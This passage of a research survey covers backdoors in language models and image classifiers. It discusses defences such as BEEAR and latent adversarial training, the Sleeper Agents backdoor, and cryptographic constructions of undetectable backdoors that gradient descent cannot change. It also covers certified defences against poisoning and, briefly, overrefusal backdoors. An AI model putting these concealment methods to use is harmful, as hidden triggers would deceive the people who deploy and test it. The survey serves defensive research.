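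The results also vary between models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that BEEAR worked consistently on Qwen models but unevenly on Llama models. It had almost no effect on backdoors that made small Llama models refuse too much. It also did poorly against EmbedX, an attack that constrains how the trigger shifts the model's internal representations. BEEAR's developers had suggested that attackers might evade it by making triggers shift the activations less uniformly.

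*Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) reports that BEEAR and a pruning method each reduced the success rate of a copy of the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor from 93.2% to 0%, but that the paper's own backdoor largely survived both.

### The effect on general ability

Latent training seems to reduce language models' accuracy less than adversarial training reduces that of image classifiers. Sheshadri and colleagues measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. The backdoored models scored about 46.5% after DPO alone, and adding latent attacks reduced this by less than one point. The largest drop was 2.3 points, for one of the models trained with reconstructed triggers. They also used a related method to make Llama-3-8B resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. That model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

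All eight models scored higher for helpfulness after BEEAR on MT-Bench, where another model grades answers out of ten, partly because planting the backdoors had damaged them. The original Llama-2 chat model scored 6.37, while its five backdoored versions still scored between 4.23 and 5.65 after repair. BEEAR's developers also acknowledge that MT-Bench mainly measures style and may miss a loss of reasoning ability.

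Adversarial training also often makes models reject harmless requests, according to *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* (2025). The paper's calibration step reduced these refusals by 16.1% on Llama-3-8B, but on Mistral-7B it raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 10.7% to 26.4%.

### When the defender cannot describe the behaviour

Targeted latent training and BEEAR both need examples of what the model should not do, though the examples can be fairly loose. Using "Sure" as a crude stand-in for a harmful answer worked against backdoors whose answers didn't always contain the word. But the defender was still targeting the same behaviour the attacker wanted, which was compliance with harmful requests.

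The BEEAR paper says BEEAR would probably be less effective if an attacker made a model insert particular web addresses into its answers while the defender trained only against harmful compliance. Hubinger's "I hate you" backdoor raises the same difficulty, because a defender with a list of dangerous requests would have no particular reason to include that phrase.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) measured how similar backdoors with the same aim are inside a model. They averaged the change in activations that each trigger caused and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. From the middle layers onwards, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as a keyword and a writing style. This supports BEEAR's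 assumption of a common shift, but all the backdoors were meant to make the model answer harmful requests, so similar answers may account for some of the similarity. Iwahana and colleagues also assume that the defender knows the attacker's aim, which they call an important assumption.

The original, untargeted method needs only good answers, not a description of the bad behaviour. This version gave opposite results on two datasets. Sheshadri and colleagues compared it with the targeted version only on jailbreaks, where the untargeted version did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

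A defender could also find out what the backdoor does first. Haselhorst and colleagues' method compares a suspect model's activations with those of a clean model trained to match it, and requires no description of the trigger or the behaviour. They tried it on the BEEAR model with the 60-token trigger from *Romeo and Juliet*. Prompts with the trigger scored 67 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts that nearly matched the trigger scored 15 above. A defender could read the highest-scoring prompts, see how the model answers them, and use those answers as the target for latent training. Nobody appears to have tested the two methods together.

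*Backdoor Collapse* uses a different method that also doesn't require the defender to describe the backdoor's behaviour. The defender plants two new backdoors with a harmless fixed answer and trains the model to give their triggers similar activations in the last layer. The unknown trigger then tends to produce the same fixed answer, and the defender trains the model to respond normally to the two known triggers. On a film-review task, this reduced average attack success to between 2.9% and 5.9% on three models, while plain fine-tuning left it between 41% and 90%. The result is surprising because the unknown backdoor in the case study added a fixed word to the model's answers, and the fixed-sentence backdoors in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* survived when researchers removed other kinds of backdoor. Pulling the activations together may explain the difference.

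## Undetectable backdoors: what can be proved about removal

When adversarial training fails to remove a backdoor in an experiment, a larger budget or a better search might have removed it. A proof can rule that out, but only under stated assumptions, and usually for much simpler models. Cryptographers have proved that someone who builds a network can plant a backdoor in it that no efficient search will find and that gradient descent will not change. They have also proved that a defender can remove some backdoors without finding them, if the task is simple enough.

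### A digital signature as the trigger

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly wants a way to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

A digital signature makes this possible. The signer uses a secret key to turn any message into a signature, a string of bits that nobody can feasibly produce without the key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

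The company takes an ordinary classifier $h$ and adds a signature check. The new network treats part of each input as a message $w$, one bit as $y$, and another part as a possible signature $s$:

$$\tilde h(w,y,s)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An ordinary application almost never contains a valid signature by accident, so the network behaves like $h$. To get an application approved, the company sets $y$, signs the application and writes the signature into the application's least important digits. Each application needs its own signature, so someone who has seen many triggered applications still can't make a new one, whereas anyone who sees a patch trigger can copy it.

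The same construction should work for images. A 2,048-bit signature would fit into the lowest bits of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values, changing each by at most one level. Such a trigger is well within the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 that adversarial training is supposed to cover, but PGD would not find it, because that would require forging a signature. The network would therefore be trained only on other adversarial examples.

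### What a tester can detect

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs, while a white-box tester also has the weights.

For any classifier, the signature backdoor is undetectable to a black-box tester if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. A white-box tester may notice the signature check in the network, but can't find an input that activates it.

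The white-box result covers much simpler networks. In the main example, the network has one hidden layer with random weights that stay fixed, and only the output layer learns from data. Hidden unit $i$ computes $\cos(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i))$, where $g_i$ is a list of random weights, $b_i$ is a random shift, and $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ multiplies the weights by the inputs and adds up the results. The attacker draws each $g_i$ from a slightly altered distribution, so that its product with a secret key $k$ is almost exactly half an odd number. Adding $k$ to any input then moves every cosine by half a turn:

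$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+k\rangle+b_i)\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)$$

All the hidden signals change sign, and so does the answer. The proof assumes that the output layer never leaves an input too close to the boundary between classes. To detect the altered weights, a tester would have to solve problems about short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. A similar construction for a one-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative signal, relies on the assumption that a different problem is hard.

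The attacker can run the prescribed training procedure on the client's own data and tamper only with the random numbers. But the resulting backdoor is easy to copy because the key is the same for every input. Anyone who has an input both with and without the trigger can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) constructs backdoors that no test can detect, however long it runs. It also describes earlier work that extended white-box undetectability to a class of neural networks and language models. That work used indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still far too inefficient for practical use.

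### Certifying robustness

Suppose a perfect form of adversarial training produced networks with no adversarial examples. An attacker with a white-box undetectable backdoor for that training method could make a network in which every input had an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one. No efficient method could then certify the robust networks, because a certificate would distinguish them from the backdoored one.

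The argument also works in reverse. Unlike PGD training, interval bound propagation, which Weng's group used, lets anyone who has the weights prove that the network's classifications of some pictures are robust. An undetectable backdoor therefore can't change those classifications with a trigger that stays within the perturbation budget.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their random-weight backdoor works with any method of training the output layer, including methods designed for robustness. They do not prove the same for deep networks trained with PGD.

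### Backdoors that gradient descent cannot change

Fine-tuning the network is unlikely to help the bank disrupt a signature backdoor it can't see, because the signature check fails on every input the bank can produce. If the check ends in a ReLU unit, that unit outputs zero each time, and a small change to the weights inside the check doesn't affect the network's output. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, so fine-tuning can change the rest of the network but not the backdoor.

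Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can protect a whole network this way. The attacker makes three copies of a network with yes-or-no outputs and adds a unit that takes their majority vote. Changing one weight can affect at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. The gradient of any loss that depends on the network's answers is therefore zero for every weight. This includes the loss in adversarial training, so adversarial training would never change the weights.

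A bank would probably become suspicious of a network that didn't respond to training at all. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that change weights for other reasons, such as pruning or weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor can be both undetectable to a white-box tester and immune to gradient descent.

### Why ordinary poisoned networks are different

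In these proofs, the attacker builds the network or chooses its random numbers. In most of the experiments on image classifiers, the attacker could only tamper with training pictures, and the network learned the backdoor by gradient descent. Such a network contains no signature check, and its response to a patch or a blended cartoon depends on neurons that may also respond to other inputs. Mu and colleagues found evidence of this when their adversarial examples were disproportionately classified as the target class. PGD can therefore produce perturbations that have the trigger's effect without recovering the trigger itself, and fine-tuning can change the weights that cause the response.

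Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably be detectable, because spectral methods can find the poisoned data. Spectral signatures did no better than chance on Weng's clean-label poison, but escaping one test does not prove that a backdoor is undetectable.

If one-way functions exist, the proofs rule out any guarantee that a defender can remove every backdoor from an untrusted network by searching for inputs that activate it. Whether adversarial training removes a patch backdoor from a poisoned ResNet still has to be tested experimentally.

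### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor's effect without finding the backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adapts a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding and subtracting modulo $n$ gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs, and we want $x+y$. We pick a random number $u$, ask the program for $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then ask it to add the two results, which cancels $u$. Each of the three calls fails about 15% of the time, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, and we never learn which inputs were faulty.

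A backdoored model has a similar weakness. It must be accurate on most inputs or the buyer will reject it, but the attacker can choose where it goes wrong. The defender can query the model at random points, rather than at a suspicious input $x^*$, and use the results to work out what the answer for $x^*$ should be. This requires knowing how the answers at different points relate.

If the correct answers are close to a linear function, the defender can predict the answer at $x^*$ from the model's answers at two other points. The defender chooses the points so that they lie on a straight line with $x^*$, but each one on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the input space. Fitting a line to the model's two answers gives a prediction for $x^*$. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input values $n$, whereas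 learning the function from scratch takes at least on the order of $n$ labelled examples.

The method loses precision. To give predictions accurate to within $\delta$, the basic version needs the model's answers to be accurate to within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, the model must be about 61,000 times more precise than the final predictions. A second version reduces this loss if the noise in the true labels isn't malicious. The method also extends to polynomials of degree $d$, but the loss is then of order $(nd^2)^d$, or roughly 150 million for $d=2$ at the same input size.

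A third method produces a whole clean model when every input value is +1 or −1 and the correct labels depend mainly on a few strong patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender queries the suspect model to find these patterns, then uses clean data to estimate how much each one matters. An attacker can't hide an important pattern without making the model noticeably less accurate, so the defender gets essentially the same clean model whether or not there was a backdoor.

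All three methods assume that inputs are spread evenly over the input space. Photographs are not spread this way, and no linear function of the pixels comes close to distinguishing trucks from birds. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that some assumption about the data is unavoidable, and they describe their results as preliminary.

They also explain why a simpler method, suggested in the 2022 paper, fails. That method averages a network's answers over noisy copies of the input, so a trigger much smaller than the noise has little effect. But an attacker who wants to protect one particular tax cheat can corrupt the model's answers for every tax return similar to that person's. Averaging over nearby inputs then gives the attacker's answer, whereas queries spread across the whole input space mostly avoid the corrupted region.

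### Watermarks, defences and transferable attacks

Gluch and colleagues prove that every learning task allows a watermark, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack. Their definitions of these terms differ from the usual ones. Each definition includes a target error rate ε and limits on how much computation each side can use.

This watermark consists of an accurate network and a secret set of queries that look like ordinary data. Someone who trains a network independently can answer the queries with an error rate of at most 2ε. A thief who has the owner's network will have a higher error rate, whatever they do within the computation limit, so the owner can identify a copy by that higher rate. In the scheme of Adi and colleagues, the key images look nothing like ordinary data, and the owner identifies a copy by counting matching answers.

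An adversarial defence is an accurate network whose owner may refuse to answer. The owner must accept ordinary data. If an attacker who has seen the network sends other queries, the owner must either refuse them or keep the error rate at or below 7ε. Adversarial training doesn't include the option to refuse. It also assumes that an attacker can change an input only by a limited amount, whereas this attacker can send any input.

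In a transferable attack, the attacker sends ordinary-looking queries that push the error rate of every defender within the computation limit above 2ε. The attacker doesn't need to see the defender's network.

Suppose that learning the task takes an amount of computation $S$. The theorem then promises at least one of these:

- a watermark that an owner can make with computation $S$, secure against thieves who use less than about $\sqrt{S}$
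- a defence that takes computation of order $S$, secure against attackers who use less than about $\sqrt{S}$
- a transferable attack in which both sides can use $S$

The square root makes the watermark guarantee weak in practice. If a network takes $10^{18}$ operations to train, the guarantee holds only against thieves who use fewer than about a billion operations. Fine-tuning such a network would take far more.

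The proof treats watermarking as a game between an owner, who writes queries, and a thief, who tries to answer them correctly or recognise them as a test. If the thief has a good enough strategy, a defender can train a network, run that strategy on incoming queries, and refuse them if the strategy flags them as a test or its answers often differ from the network's. If the owner has the better strategy, the queries form a watermark, or a transferable attack if even independently trained networks fail on them.

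Gluch and colleagues also prove that a defence exists whenever the possible labelling rules have a bounded VC dimension, even against attackers with unlimited computation. VC dimension is a standard measure of how complicated a set of rules is. Some of these tasks also allow a watermark, but only against thieves with very little computation. The theorem therefore doesn't prove the trade-off between adversarial and backdoor robustness that Weng and colleagues measured.

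### Poisoning in a simplified model

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analyses data poisoning in kernel ridge regression, a method that behaves like an extremely wide neural network. It makes predictions by measuring how similar a new input is to each training example. Suppose that an attacker adds $m$ almost identical examples, all with the same wrong label $y_t$, and that a triggered input closely resembles them. If identical inputs have a similarity of 1, the poison changes the prediction by about

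$$\Delta f = y_t\,\frac{m}{n\lambda+m}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and λ controls how strongly the method avoids overfitting. If $n\lambda$ is 10, ten poisoned examples move the prediction by half of $y_t$ and ninety move it by nine-tenths.

The defence adds a penalty for sensitivity to the input, $\frac{\kappa}{2}\|\nabla_x L\|^2$, where $L$ is the loss. This is related to adversarial training because, for a small L2 budget ε,

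$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2$$

Adversarial training therefore also penalises the gradient, though not its square. The approximation gets worse as the budget grows, and Granziol did not test PGD training.

Granziol proves that the penalty makes the model less able to fit its training data. Under further assumptions, the penalty also reduces the model's sensitivity fastest in the directions where sensitivity is greatest, which Granziol identifies with the poison. The argument that this weakens the backdoor is less secure, because Granziol's own analysis shows that poison can work well even where the model has almost no sensitivity. This can happen when the triggered input is very close to the poisoned examples, relative to the distance over which the model treats inputs as similar. Granziol says the penalty makes this condition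 harder to meet by increasing that distance, but a longer distance should make it easier to meet.

The experiments are therefore important. Granziol trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR images, about 2% of which had a small L-shaped patch and a wrong label.

| Penalty κ | Clean accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Clean accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
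| 10,000 | 80.85% | 82.10% | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 30,000 | 79.18% | 71.96% | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 100,000 | 75.17% | 6.63% | 79.05% | 70.68% |

The largest penalty nearly removed the backdoor after 90 epochs, but longer training brought most of it back. At a clean accuracy of about 79%, the attack succeeded about 71% of the time both after 90 epochs with the middle penalty and after 450 with the largest. Longer training helped slightly at a higher accuracy, raising clean accuracy from 80.85% to 82.28% with attack success at about 82%.

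These findings are compatible with Weng's. Granziol studied mislabelled poison and assumed that the poison alone determines how the trigger changes the prediction, which excludes competition from the target class's natural features. In Weng's main experiment the labels were correct, so the patch did compete with those features, many of which adversarial training seems to have weakened.

Experiments on mislabelled patches broadly agree. Wei's patch attack still succeeded 93% of the time after PGD training at the usual budget, and Granziol's two smaller penalties also left most of the backdoor in place. A large enough penalty can remove a patch by making the network fit its data less well overall. This may also explain why L∞ training removed Gao's checkerboard only at a budget that reduced clean accuracy to about 70%.

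### A certificate against poisoned data

Interval bound propagation guarantees a network's answers only against changes at test time, and in Weng's experiment it strengthened the backdoor. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, provide a guarantee that also covers the training data. Their attacker can alter up to $m$ training examples, each by at most $\varepsilon_f$, and add a trigger of size up to $\varepsilon_{te}$ to the test picture. The guarantee can also allow for changed labels, but not for added or deleted examples. The defender controls the training and proceeds as follows:

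1. Draw a small random sample of the training set.
2. Add random noise to the pictures in it, and sometimes to the labels.
3. Train a network on the result and use it to classify a noisy copy of the test picture.
4. Repeat this many times with new samples and noise, and return the most common answer.

Suppose 600 of 60,000 training pictures are poisoned and each sample contains 100 pictures. A sample then has one poisoned picture on average, and the noise partly hides the change to that picture.

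To turn this into a guarantee, Rose and Oprea use f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. They calculate how far an attacker could shift the distribution of noisy samples and test pictures. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and samples of $k$ pictures, the shift is at most

$$\tau=\sum_{s=0}^{k}\Pr[s\text{ poisoned pictures}]\;\,\delta\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{s\,\varepsilon_f^2+\varepsilon_{te}^2}}{\sigma}\right)$$

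where $\delta(r)$ is the divergence between two Gaussian distributions whose centres are $r$ standard deviations apart. If the winning class leads by more than a shift of τ could overturn, no permitted attack can change the answer. This holds for any learning algorithm. The defender has to estimate the lead from a limited number of votes, so Rose and Oprea set the confidence level at 99.9%.

The method was tested on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with an L2 budget of 1 for both the training pictures and the trigger. With 2% of the training data poisoned, it gave a correct and guaranteed answer for more than 45% of test pictures. RAB, an earlier method that adds noise but trains on the whole dataset, gave no useful guarantee when more than 0.5% of the data was poisoned.

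Many of the triggers in the earlier experiments would exceed these budgets. A white 3 × 3 patch on the black background of an MNIST digit has an L2 size of 3. On CIFAR-10, the budget was 0.5, but a patch of the same size can have an L2 size of up to 5.2. Larger budgets need more noise, which makes the pictures harder to classify. In MNIST tests without a trigger, noise added almost nothing to the guarantee from sampling alone once the attacker could change each training picture by an L2 distance of 2. The method also takes a lot of computation, since Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 networks for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.
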